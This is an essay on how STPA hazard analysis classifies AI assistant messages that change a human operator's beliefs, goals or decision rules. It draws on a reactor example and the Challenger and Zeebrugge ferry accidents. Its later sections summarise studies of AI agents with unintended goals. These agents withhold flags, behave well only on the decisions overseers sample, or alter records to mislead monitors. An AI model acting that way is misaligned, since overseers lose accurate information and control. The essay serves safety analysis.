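# AI messages that change an operator's goals or decision rules: how STPA hazard analysis classifies and finds them

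## What do "process model" and "control algorithm" mean when the controller is a person?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could kill people, wreck equipment or cause some other serious loss, ideally before it is built. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in the *STPA Handbook*, and SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) now defines its terms, steps and expected deliverables. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely. Chemical processing uses it less, and an older method called HAZOP is common there. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes STPA's use on frontier AI as having recently begun. *Systematic Hazard Analysis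 for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists LLM agents (programs that act through a large language model) among the possible controllers in a system, along with people, teams and ordinary software.

STPA treats the human operator as part of the system. When an operator does something dangerous, the analyst looks for the reason mainly in what the operator believed about the process (the process model) and how the operator used those beliefs to choose an action (the control algorithm).

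An AI assistant that can only send the operator text can still affect both what the operator believes about the plant and how they decide what to do. It may misreport a temperature. It may also, without misreporting anything, persuade the operator that tonight's production target matters more than usual, or that one alarm isn't enough to act on. An operator who takes that advice can make a fatal mistake even with an accurate picture of the plant. Whether an STPA analyst would think to look for such messages depends on how much "process model" and "control algorithm" cover when the controller is a person.

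### The four steps

STPA treats safety as a matter of keeping a system's behaviour within limits. Component failure is just one way to lose that control, though older hazard analysis mostly assumes that accidents begin with something breaking. Leveson and Thomas are more interested in accidents where nothing broke, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs registered the ground, but unfolding the legs also set off those sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors worked and the software met its requirements, but control was lost because nothing in the design kept the engines running until the craft had landed.

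The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a ruined vessel, a polluted river or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. If a chemical plant releases a toxic gas and the wind carries it away from the town, the release is still a hazard even though nobody is hurt, because people would have died with a different wind. The wind is not a hazard in this sense because the plant's designers can't control it. Negating each hazard gives a constraint that the system has to satisfy, such as "the plant must not release toxic gas".

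The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, which STPA calls the control structure. A controller is a person or machine that issues control actions to keep a process within safe limits. Control actions run down the diagram from each controller to whatever it has authority over, and feedback runs back up. Other information can pass sideways between controllers. Leveson and Thomas define "control" broadly enough to include managers assigning priorities and an airline issuing standard operating procedures. They also warn that the arrows don't imply obedience. A pilot can disregard an instruction from air traffic control, sometimes for good reason, and the diagram still shows the instruction as control.

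In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions one at a time and asks when each would be dangerous. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that leads to a hazard in a stated context. There are four ways for this to happen, and the handbook's running example, a computer that brakes an aircraft's wheels automatically, has a case of each:

- The controller doesn't give the action. The computer fails to brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.
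- The controller gives it when it shouldn't. The computer brakes during a normal take-off.
- The timing or the order is wrong. The computer brakes too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The computer lets go of the brakes before the aircraft is down to taxi speed.

The context in a UCA has to be the true state of the world. "The computer brakes during a normal take-off" is a proper UCA, but Leveson and Thomas mark "The computer brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" as a mistake, because it mixes a cause into the description of the behaviour. This rule matters a lot when the controller is a person. The UCA records only that the operator did the wrong thing in a given situation, and leaves open whether the operator misread the situation or read it correctly and chose badly.

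In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes by writing loss scenarios. These describe what could cause each UCA, or how a good control action could fail between the controller and the process, for example because of a broken valve or a cut wire.

### Inside the controller

A thermostat is a simple controller whose goal is to keep a room within a temperature range. It uses feedback from a sensor to update its model of the room, and it sends hot air, cold air or nothing depending on that model.

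The process model represents how things are. Leveson and Thomas define it as the internal beliefs a controller uses to make decisions. A machine's beliefs are the values of its software variables, while a person's are beliefs in the ordinary sense, and engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. Besides current gauge readings, the model includes beliefs about what the process did earlier, what it can do, what it will do next, the state of the surroundings and what other controllers are doing. So an operator who fails to act because she wrongly thinks a colleague has already acted has a flawed process model, even if she has every fact about the machinery right.

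The control algorithm is how the controller gets from its process model to an action. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) says it determines the appropriate control actions "given current beliefs". The handbook's definition is a little wider because the choice can also depend on earlier inputs and outputs "and other factors". In software, the algorithm is code that an engineer can read. For a person, Leveson and Thomas use looser names, such as operating procedures, decision-making rules or simply decision-making, and note that training, procedures and past experience may shape it.

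That remark is most of what the basic method offers on the subject, and the analogy with a machine is loose here because nobody wrote the operator's algorithm. Part of it may be written in a binder in the control room. The rest is habit, judgement and whatever the operator cares about, which no analyst can print out and check. The analogy still distinguishes the part of the controller that represents the situation from the part that turns that representation into an action, and either can go wrong while the other is fine. Leveson keeps this distinction in her latest restatement, where flawed human decision-making and an incorrect mental model appear as separate sources of accidents. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, makes it part of the analyst's routine. For a driver who doesn't brake while an automated parking system is steering towards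 an obstacle, the analyst looks for false beliefs (the driver thinks the system will brake by itself) and, separately, for unsafe decisions.

Leveson and Thomas state in an appendix that any controller must have a goal, and the thermostat has one. But the basic loop has only two compartments, beliefs and algorithm, and neither is labelled "goal" (some later models of the controller do show goals separately). The thermostat suggests why this could matter. If somebody turns its dial down to 10 degrees in a room at 15, the heating stays off and the people in the room are cold. Yet the sensor works, the model of the room is accurate, and the step from model to action is exactly the one the maker intended.

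### Four reasons for an unsafe control action

To explain why a controller would give an unsafe action, or withhold a needed one, Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons:

1. The controller itself fails. They mean this for physical controllers: a computer breaks down or loses power.
2. The control algorithm is inadequate.
3. Another controller sends it an unsafe control input.
4. The process model is inadequate.

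One braking system scenario shows an inadequate control algorithm in a human crew. The brakes behave abnormally, and the cockpit displays a fault indication for the brake computer. The crew should switch the computer off, but they don't, because their operating procedures never specified doing so in response to a fault indication. The indication is correct, and the crew can make this error without being wrong about the aircraft.

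The brake computer's scenario involves an inadequate process model. While the anti-skid function is operating as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing, the wheel-speed signal may briefly reach zero. The computer then wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. Its rule of not braking a stationary aircraft is sound, so the failure comes entirely from the error in its process model.

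The two causes also need different fixes. The crew needs a new line in the procedures; a better fault indication wouldn't help them. The computer needs a better way to tell a locked wheel from a parked aircraft, not a new braking rule. The practical reason for keeping the two causes apart is that an analyst who misclassifies one may recommend a fix that doesn't work.

An AI assistant can be a source of unsafe control input only if its messages count as control. Leveson and Thomas tie control to authority and purposeful decisions, so the ability to influence somebody is not enough. They do discuss one machine that seems to have authority over people. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, issues advisories to climb or descend, and pilots are required to follow them, so "in some respects TCAS controls the pilots". A text assistant that an operator may freely ignore has less authority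 than that. Whether its messages are control inputs or just information depends on how much authority the plant has given it, and perhaps on how much operators have come to give it in practice.

Leveson and Thomas give more detailed guidance on the process model than on the control algorithm. They list four ways a controller can come to hold a false belief: the feedback was wrong, the controller misread or ignored correct feedback, the feedback came late or never, or the design didn't provide for it. They also list many things the controller might hold beliefs about, and they insist that the analyst explain why the feedback was bad. For the control algorithm, they list three general flaws: someone carried out the specified algorithm badly, the specification was flawed, or it was once adequate but things have changed. They leave the specific reasons to be worked out for each application. For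 security analysis, they add that an adversary might introduce the flaw, which acknowledges that an outsider can alter a control algorithm, but they give no human example.

Real accidents often justify the attention to beliefs. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart after maintenance. The operators had kept heating it when it was already too hot, had not responded to alarms, and had not used the manual trip switches that would have shut it down. Leveson argues that the operators' process models explain most of this. They considered alarms and pressure swings normal during a start-up. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Everybody, including the designers, believed that a runaway reaction was impossible because the liquid being heated, ethylbenzene, could not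 react with the catalyst. The operators' work instructions were also incomplete, which is a fault in the control algorithm. Still, judging by this account, operators who knew what was happening inside the reactor would almost certainly have used the switches.

### A reactor and five messages

In the next example, an invented chemical plant, the operator does know. The reactor can run away if it gets too hot, so its temperature has a safe limit. The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is a reactor temperature above that limit. The operator is the controller, temperature readings and alarms are the feedback, and the control action of interest is the trip, a command that shuts the reactor down. An AI assistant can only write text on a screen beside the operator's displays. It can't trip the reactor, block a trip, open a valve or alter a reading.

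The UCA is: *operator does not trip the reactor when its temperature is above the safe limit*. As the method requires, the context is the reactor's real temperature, whatever the operator may think it is. Any of these five messages could produce it:

1. "Sensor 4 reads high, the true temperature is normal."
2. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight."
3. "Wait for a second alarm before tripping."
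4. "A good shift is one without a trip."
5. "Do not trip."

The message about sensor 4 is a belief-changing message because it changes what the operator believes about the state or behaviour of the process. An operator who accepts it thinks the reactor is cool enough, and given that belief, leaving the reactor alone is sensible. The brake computer made the same mistake, but it was misled by a flickering wheel-speed signal instead of a sentence.

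The messages about the batch and the good shift are goal-changing messages, which alter what operators try to achieve, how they rank their goals, or what they count as success. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" changes the ranking of two goals the operator presumably already had, finishing the batch and keeping the reactor safe. "A good shift is one without a trip" changes how the operator will judge the shift, so that a trip counts as a failure even when it prevents an explosion.

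"Wait for a second alarm" is a rule-changing message because it alters how the operator gets from beliefs and goals to an action. The operator may still want safety as much as ever and may recognize that the first alarm is genuine, but the rule now requires a second alarm before tripping the reactor, and there may not be time to wait for one. "Do not trip" is a direct instruction, which names the action to avoid without supplying a new fact, goal or rule.

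In practice, an operator may read more into any of these messages than it says. Someone told only "do not trip" might assume that the assistant has seen something reassuring in the data, in which case the message has changed a belief. If the operator takes the messages literally, however, only the one about sensor 4 gives a false picture of the reactor, though all five lead to the same UCA, in which the operator does not trip the hot reactor. After any of the other four, the operator could read the temperature aloud correctly and still not trip. The analyst then has to work out what the message changed in the operator and where in the control loop to record that change.

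## Where have STPA's authors and users placed an operator's goals?

If the reactor operator accepts the message "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" and doesn't trip the hot reactor, the analyst needs somewhere to record that the operator's priorities changed. Since 2011, STPA's authors and users have put goals outside the controller, inside its process model, inside its control algorithm and, more recently, in a separate compartment. Recording the change under the wrong heading can lead to the wrong fix, as with the aircraft brakes.

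### A goal that comes with the job

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) presents STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her theory of accidents, on which STPA rests. She takes four conditions for a controller from control theory. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of the process (or be one), and be able to find out the process's state. The reactor operator meets the last three with the trip command, an understanding of the reaction, and the temperature readings.

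In STAMP, Leveson defines a controller's goal as the safety constraints it has to enforce. For example, a control structure that protects a town's drinking water has the goal of keeping contaminants such as *E. coli* away from the public. The plant would give the reactor operator the goal of keeping the temperature below the safe limit. The definition leaves out operators' other goals, such as finishing the batch, avoiding an argument with the day shift or getting home on time. Taken strictly, it also doesn't allow a message to change the operator's goal, because an operator who stops enforcing the constraint after reading the message is still required to enforce it.

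Leveson argues that a good accident model has to examine the goals and motives behind people's behaviour. She also describes managers who set objectives and leave their staff to work out how to meet them. She says these managers need to spell out the values they want people to apply, and to have an effective way of passing those values down the organisation. A shift manager who told the operator to put the batch first would be passing down such a value. But she divides what can go wrong in a controller's operation into inputs, control algorithm and process model, so the analyst has to fit the operator's changed priorities into one of the three.

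Leveson's thermostat example suggests, oddly, that goals belong in the process model. When she introduces the goal condition, her example of a goal is maintaining the set point, the thermostat's target temperature. She later lists the set point in the thermostat's process model, along with the current temperature and perhaps a few laws about how the temperature changes. Treating the target as a fact does no harm in a thermostat, where it is one more stored number. But an operator can know perfectly well that the plant puts safety first and still care more about the batch. If the analyst records that as a flaw in the process model, the obvious remedy is to give the operator facts the operator already has. Leveson and Thomas later defined the process model as a set of beliefs, which leaves less room for including goals in it.

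An operator's goals fit more naturally in the control algorithm. Leveson counts the procedures that people use as algorithms, and says an algorithm can become unsafe because it was designed wrongly at the start, because the process changed, or because someone modified it badly. Maintenance programmers make such modifications to software, while Leveson attributes changes in people's algorithms to natural adaptation. She writes that people's algorithms are influenced by feedback and experimentation over time, as well as by training and procedures.

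The message "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" fits well under the control algorithm, because an operator who accepts it has adapted a sound rule badly. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" is harder to place. An operator who accepts it may still know the procedure for a hot reactor and think it a good one, but has a different priority tonight. An analyst can classify this message under the control algorithm only by taking "algorithm" to mean everything that happens between belief and action.

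The analyst could also record the message itself as an unsafe input. Leveson points out that higher-level controllers control each controller, and that what they send down may be wrong or missing. Her example comes from a friendly-fire accident involving F-15 fighters and Black Hawk helicopters, in which the F-15 pilots had been given a faulty rule from above. They had instructions to switch to a radio mode without anti-jamming for listed types of aircraft that couldn't receive the protected broadcasts. Black Hawks couldn't receive them either, but the list omitted them, so their crews didn't hear the fighters.

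When a message gives an operator a bad decision rule, "unsafe input" and "flawed algorithm" both apply, because the rule arrived as input and became part of the operator's algorithm. An analyst who records only the flawed algorithm may recommend retraining the operator without looking at who sent the message.

### Asking what the operator wanted

Leveson's diagram used the same box for human and machine controllers, and researchers at MIT began adding detail for humans. Margaret Stringfellow drew up a taxonomy of human and organisational error in 2010. In 2014 Cameron Thornberry added two causal categories for human controllers, bringing the total to five. The new categories were flawed detection or interpretation of feedback, and equipment that makes the wrong action easy to take. Both are useful, but they concern what operators perceive and what the equipment lets them do. Neither covers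 an operator who perceives everything correctly but has the wrong goal.

Megan France's master's thesis of 2017, *Engineering for Humans*, brought goals in by name. As Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, summarise it, France has the analyst ask three questions about an operator:

1. How did the operator choose which action to perform?
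2. What does the operator know or believe about the system?
3. How did the operator come to have that knowledge or those beliefs?

France puts goals under the question about how the operator chooses, which in STPA's terms groups them with the control algorithm. The analyst asks what goals there were, whether any of them conflicted, and whether the designer's goals differed from the operator's. Under the same question, the analyst also considers the alternatives open to the operator, the effects of time pressure and fatigue, and whether the operator acted from habit, followed a rule or reasoned from a mental model.

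Her prompts suit the reactor messages well. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" settles a conflict between two goals in favour of the wrong one. "A good shift is one without a trip" sets the operator's goal against the designer's, since the designer put in the trip for operators to use. But while one of her three questions covers where the operator's beliefs came from, none covers where the operator's goals came from. An analyst could establish that the operator had put production first without finding out that an assistant had suggested it an hour earlier.

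Phillips and colleagues used France's prompts on a real problem in a port area in the Netherlands. Trucks bound for one container terminal often have to pass the entrances of others. When a terminal closes because of high winds, a computer failure or a lack of capacity, trucks waiting for it block other traffic. The port puts up signs diverting them to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs and head for the closed terminal, and the road layout makes it impossible to force them to divert.

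The analysis drew on port documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of the port's management. It produced ten system constraints, 92 UCAs and more than 400 loss scenarios, for which Phillips and colleagues designed 29 measures. They list 22 scenarios for the most important UCA, in which a driver goes to a terminal that has closed or is about to close. In these scenarios, the driver may not notice the signs, may not know that the terminal has closed, or may think it will soon reopen. The driver may also get conflicting messages, or nobody may explain the consequences of ignoring the diversion.

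Nearly all of the 22 scenarios concern what the driver knew, believed or heard. Although France's prompts cover goals, none of these scenarios gives the driver's goal as the cause. The closest is one in which the driver has information about the benefits of ignoring the diversion, such as jumping ahead in the queue. The reason may be the habits of STPA analysts, or that these analysts had interviewed managers and no drivers. The omission affects the remedies, because the 29 measures come directly from the scenarios. For example, the measure for a driver who doesn't notice the signs is to direct the driver's attention to them, which won't help with a driver who has read them and wants to be first through the gate.

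Phillips and colleagues were also dissatisfied, but they object more generally that people don't control things as machines do, with an internal algorithm that takes in sensor readings and triggers actuators. Emotions, fatigue, plans, other people's intentions and the gap between how things are and how the person wants them to be all affect a decision. They note that France had said much the same about algorithms in her thesis. They prefer an approach by the psychologists John Flach and Fred Voorhorst, in which a decision emerges from the interaction between a person and the surroundings. People look for whatever might bring them closer to their goals, try it, and adjust.

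They also found that answering any one of France's three questions tended to answer the other two, because operators' beliefs affect their choices. So they replaced the three with a single three-part question, which covers first what the person is trying to achieve, then how the person represents the system and what opportunities for action the surroundings offer.

When they went back to the same UCA with the new prompts, they immediately identified drivers' goals. Drivers have to meet deadlines and comply with limits on driving hours. They also need rest, and they want to please their managers and get home. The port's managers may have assumed that drivers wanted to follow the diversions when making deliveries, but drivers mainly wanted to deliver. Some might drive up to the closed gate to see for themselves. The main remedy suggested was now to make it clear to drivers that the holding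 area offers the earliest way into the terminal once it reopens. Unlike a clearer sign, this would work on a driver who already understands the signs.

The comparison is a weak experiment. The same analysts made both passes, so the second benefited from the first, and they tried the new prompts on only one UCA. Phillips and colleagues call their results preliminary and concede that their approach takes more time and more knowledge of psychology than France's, which she kept simple for engineers.

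The overlap they found is also less damaging to STPA than it may look. STPA already assumes that beliefs feed into choices, so asking about choices will turn up beliefs, but that doesn't make a false belief and a competing goal the same cause. Suppose one driver thinks the terminal is open, while another knows it's closed and wants a place at the front of the queue. Both drive to the gate, but only the first would turn round on hearing that it's closed. Their objection to algorithms is a fair warning against taking the machine analogy literally, but an analyst can heed it and still ask whether the driver was misinformed.

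The port study does treat messages between people as possible causes. One of its UCAs is a driver telling others over social media to head for a closed terminal. In one scenario, a driver hears from colleagues or an employer that ignoring the diversion will get a truck in. These senders can't steer the truck and have no formal authority over the driver, but they can influence what the driver does. The reactor assistant is in roughly the same position.

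### Commands from other controllers

Appendix G of the 2018 handbook has a more detailed model of the controller. Leveson and Thomas thought the older diagram was too abstract and wanted to show people and automation separately. In the new model, a person updates mental models and generates control actions. Leveson and Thomas keep both functions in one compartment because separating them could hide how they interact. The person generates actions using, among other things, mental models of the process, the automation, the environment and the other controllers. None of these four models represents what the person is trying to achieve.

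Leveson and Thomas state in the appendix that commands from other controllers affect how a person generates control actions. A pilot, for instance, is partly under the control of air traffic controllers, the airline's operations centre and onboard systems such as TCAS. A command can therefore affect the operator's choice directly, without first creating a false belief. In the reactor example, "Do not trip" is such a command, at least if the operator treats the assistant as having some authority.

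Leveson and Thomas's remark that TCAS in some respects controls the pilots comes from a footnote, which adds that pilots can enter settings that control how TCAS generates its advisories, so control runs in both directions. They expect more such "partnerships" between people and automation, and more trouble coordinating them. The reactor operator and the assistant could easily end up in one if the operator chooses what the assistant watches for and the assistant's messages then influence what the operator does.

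An unclear division of authority makes this more dangerous. According to Leveson and Thomas, the US aviation regulator defines the relationship between pilots and airline operations centres as 50/50 for certain decisions. They warn that confusion about who is deciding can cause accidents, and say it already has.

Commands are still a narrow category. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" doesn't order the operator to do anything in particular, and an assistant might phrase it as a friendly reminder. Leveson and Thomas allow for commands but then direct the analyst back to the operator's beliefs. When writing scenarios, the analyst has to determine how the dangerous context could arise and "why the controller might be confused about the current context". But the operator who puts the batch first isn't confused about the reactor. Their list of specifically human problems also emphasizes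 beliefs, since it includes complacency and overreliance on automation as reasons why a person's mental model might be wrong.

Leveson and Thomas go further with machines, noting that in some systems outsiders can change an automated controller's algorithm directly, and the person in charge may not know. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might update the software over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. A message that gives an operator a new rule of thumb makes a comparable change to how a person decides, though the operator can read it and refuse. The appendix has no matching entry for people. Leveson and Thomas call the model "almost surely incomplete" and advise analysts not to use it as a checklist.

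### A compartment for responsibilities

Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, has since given goals their own place in a generic model of a controller. The model appears in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a set of training slides that he was still circulating in 2025. It has six elements, which the analyst uses to explain why a controller would give an unsafe action even though some input correctly described the situation. The slides also reproduce his 2017 diagram, which has no box for goals and whose decision-making box lists the same three flaws that Leveson had given for the control algorithm.

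- Responsibilities are what the controller has to achieve, and Thomas gives "desired end states" as an example. A controller might have the job of always assigning something to every request, even in circumstances where that is dangerous.
- Decision-making, or the control algorithm, selects the action. A controller might fall back on a backup strategy that triggers the wrong command.
- The process model holds the controller's beliefs.
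- Interpretation turns what comes in into updated beliefs. The controller might fail to update a belief, update it wrongly or update it too late. If two inputs conflict, it might assume that the wrong one is right.
- The current state is the condition the controller itself is in. It may have failed, or be running in a degraded mode.
- Inputs are feedback, control actions from other controllers and any other information.

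Thomas distinguishes three kinds of responsibilities. Fixed responsibilities are part of the design, such as a software rule that nobody can change during operation. Dynamic responsibilities can be selected in real time, for example by an external control action. The controller develops adaptive responsibilities for itself and changes them as needed. This improves on the earlier versions because it allows a goal to change while the system is running, and allows something outside the controller to change it.

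This model separates the five reactor messages fairly cleanly. All arrive as inputs. "Sensor 4 reads high, the true temperature is normal" goes through interpretation and changes the process model. "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" changes decision-making. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" and "A good shift is one without a trip" change responsibilities. The second does so almost literally, since it describes a desired end state. "Do not trip" may change none of the other elements and remain an input that the operator obeys.

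Thomas also says that when an input is itself an unsafe control action (UCA), the analyst must make sure it is on the list of UCAs and analyse it like any other. If the assistant counts as a controller of the operator, "assistant tells the operator not to trip when the reactor is above the safe limit" becomes a UCA, and the analyst has to explain why the assistant would send that message. The analysis therefore covers the sender, which France's questions could miss.

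It's harder to say whether the batch message makes the operator's responsibilities dynamic or adaptive. If the plant has authorised the assistant to set priorities for the shift, its message is an external control action and the new responsibility is dynamic. If it hasn't, the operator has personally changed the responsibility by following a suggestion, which looks adaptive, even though the message is worded the same. An analyst who looks only for external control actions will find the message in the first case but may miss it in the second, where nobody thought of the assistant as giving orders.

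The word "responsibilities" can also mean either the duties in the operator's job description or the end state the operator actually wants. The assistant's message changes the end state the operator wants tonight, but no message from the assistant changes the operator's assigned duty to keep the reactor below its limit. Thomas's "desired end states" can cover both meanings, but his sample scenario concerns a controller that is responsible "by design" for something, which is the job-description meaning. He has blanked out the details of his examples, which come from real projects, so a reader can't tell whether that controller was a person or software. An analyst who copied the operator's responsibilities from the job description into this compartment would find nothing wrong with them. To make full use of the compartment with people, the analyst also has to ask France's question about the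 difference between the designer's goals and the operator's.

### When an AI has the wrong goal

A standard worry in AI safety is that an AI system will pursue something other than what its developers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a table of ways people could lose control of a system containing AI. The entry describes an AI that has different goals from the ones its designers intended, and obeys its controller only when this doesn't interfere with its own goals. The table lists the type of cause as "Controller process model failure".

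The controller in this study is a human overseer, and the AI is part of the process that the human controls. The flawed process model is therefore the human's, not the AI's: the human doesn't know the AI's goals. Barrett and colleagues put the AI's goals and objectives first in their list of things the human may misunderstand, which also includes its capabilities, past behaviour and capacity for deception.

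Barrett and colleagues work through an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read terrorism suspects' chats and flag any that suggest a bomb plot. The agent's developers have trained it to value privacy highly, so it doesn't flag some conversations where a flag would identify the people involved, and the agency misses serious threats. They code this as "Inadequate operation; flawed process model". The agent operates inadequately, and the overseers' process model is flawed because it omits the consequences of the agent's concern for privacy.

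This classification makes sense from the overseers' position, because the agent's goal is a fact about the thing they are supposed to control, and if they knew it they could retrain the agent or take it out of service. If the agent were the controller, its concern for privacy would instead belong with its responsibilities in Thomas's model, or with its control algorithm in the older models. So to interpret "flawed process model" in such a table, the reader needs to know whose process model it is.

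Barrett and colleagues place the AI's unwanted goals in the human's process model, but they place the human's own competing goals in the human's control algorithm. The second choice agrees with France's. In one of their scenarios, human controllers recognise that they need to take an AI system offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to. Their organisation may depend on it for revenue, an essential service may rely on it, or powerful backers may want it to keep running. Barrett and colleagues classify this scenario under "inadequate control algorithm". It is similar to the case of the reactor operator who knows the temperature and still wants to finish the batch. The same heading covers a change of leadership that puts economic growth ahead of AI safety and relaxes the safeguards too soon.

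One study can't establish how analysts of AI systems generally classify goals, and this one covers a deliberately simple arrangement. Its chat-monitoring agent sends flags to a human intelligence officer, and Barrett and colleagues consider how the agent might mislead the people checking its work. It might predict which of its decisions they will sample and behave well on those, or alter the text of a conversation so that its decision looks correct. In each case, people end up with false or missing information. None of the scenarios involves the agent's messages changing what the officers or overseers are trying to achieve, or how they decide.

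Barrett and colleagues mention "control inversion", Anthony Aguirre's term for an AI coming to control the people who are supposed to control it. They raise it in a scenario about an AI that has learned an unintended goal and may have its own model of the human controller. But they exclude systems in which an AI assists a human controller from the study's scope and leave them for future work. The reactor operator with an assistant is such a system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the other 2025 study, dealt with a coding agent that might insert backdoors into software and so expose sensitive information, as Barrett and colleagues describe it. That case is less like the reactor operator's, because a coding agent can do its damage through the code it writes, without persuading an operator of anything.

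## How can a message change a decision without changing what the operator believes about the process?

An assistant could persuade the operator not to trip the reactor without creating any false beliefs about the reactor. It could change which goal the operator puts first, or what the operator considers a good shift. It could get the operator to demand more evidence, follow a rule of thumb or stop checking something. It could also simply suggest an action.

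Official inquiries into several well-known accidents describe people influencing each other in these ways. None of the cases involved an AI, and nobody in them was trying to cause an accident. They show that such influence happens, but not how often an AI's messages would succeed in the same ways. They are also less clear-cut than the invented reactor example, because people who press a colleague to change priorities usually offer some facts as well.

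### Putting another goal first

The message "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" changes the operator's decision only when finishing the batch conflicts with another goal. While the reactor stays below its temperature limit, the operator can accept the message and behave exactly as before, because keeping the reactor cool doesn't stop the batch from finishing. Once the temperature passes the limit, the operator has to choose between tripping the reactor and finishing the batch, and the message changes that choice. The operator still knows the temperature, the chemistry and the trip procedure. The change should end with the shift, because the message applies only to tonight, though an operator who has put production first once may do it more easily the next time.

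Something similar happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rings would be too stiff in the cold to seal in time. The company held a teleconference with NASA, which participants later described in testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. NASA managers disputed the recommendation, and Thiokol's staff left the line to talk among themselves.

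Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and a colleague went on arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol had asked for five minutes off the line, but returned after about thirty and recommended launching.

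Mason asked Lund to look at the same data as somebody with other responsibilities, which for a manager would include the schedule and the customer. His request contained no information about O-rings. The Commission's explanation of the reversal also concerned goals. It concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center supports this explanation. He recalls Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, so the other managers had apparently not been persuaded by the data by then.

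But Lund also heard new technical arguments. Mason testified that the group discussed tests in which engineers had cut pieces out of O-rings, which still sealed with cuts an eighth of an inch deep. The managers also reasoned that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first one didn't. These are claims about the process, and Lund may have believed them. He and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as an unemotional review of the facts that ended in a judgement call. Nobody can now separate the effect of the "management hat" remark from the effect of these arguments, so an analyst would do best to record both a possible change of goals and a possible change of beliefs.

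### Changing what counts as success

The effect of the message "A good shift is one without a trip" would probably last longer than that of the message about the batch, because it gives operators a way to score every shift, not just tonight's. Most shifts pass without a trip anyway, so an operator who adopts this measure will seem to be doing well for months. When the reactor finally overheats, the operator can see that it's too hot and still regard the trip as a failure to avoid.

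A ferry company did something like this with departure times. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized. The formal investigation that year, under Mr Justice Sheen, confirmed 188 deaths, and MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* puts the toll at 193. (MAIB is the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which the British government set up partly because of this accident.)

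Sheen's report reproduces a memo that the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge had sent to his assistant managers the previous August. He complained that people seemed satisfied when a ship sailed two or three minutes early. He wanted fully loaded ships to leave 15 minutes early, and he told his staff to put pressure on the first officer if he was too slow. The memo set no end date for these instructions, and the ferry sank more than six months after he sent it.

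The memo changed what the company's shore staff counted as a good departure without containing anything false about the ship, and the staff were supposed to pass the pressure on to the officers. It is harder to say whether the memo contributed to this sailing. The master didn't know the doors were open, so an analyst who looks only at him will find a flawed process model rather than a decision to save time. To find the effect of the company's priorities, the analyst has to ask why nobody had made sure the doors were shut.

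### Asking for more proof

A message can lead an operator to demand better evidence before acting, even if the operator's beliefs about the process stay the same. For example, an operator who is fairly sure that the reactor is too hot would normally trip it, but may hold off after reading "Wait for a second alarm before tripping", despite being just as sure as before.

How much evidence people demand depends on which side has to prove its case. In a normal flight review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready, and if it couldn't, the shuttle stayed on the ground. Boisjoly told the Commission that the teleconference reversed this, and the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund likewise said that he and his colleagues had always defended their readiness to fly, but that evening they found themselves trying to prove that the motor wouldn't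 work, and they couldn't.

Lund had said he didn't know how far below 53°F they could safely launch. At that temperature, the coldest of any previous launch, some hot gas had got past an O-ring. Normally, this uncertainty would be a reason to delay the launch. But if the engineers have to prove that launching is dangerous, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to go ahead, so the decision can reverse without anyone changing their beliefs about the O-rings.

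The standard was also impossible to meet. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals on the flight had held. A proof that all the seals would fail would therefore have been wrong. The engineers had evidence that the cold made failure more likely, which would ordinarily have been more than enough.

Nobody quoted in the testimony told Thiokol to prove that the launch was unsafe. Boisjoly inferred that demand from the tone of the meeting and NASA's comments. In one of those comments, George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but he also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said that NASA's comments made little difference to him. An analyst searching a transcript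 might not find any one sentence that raised the standard of proof.

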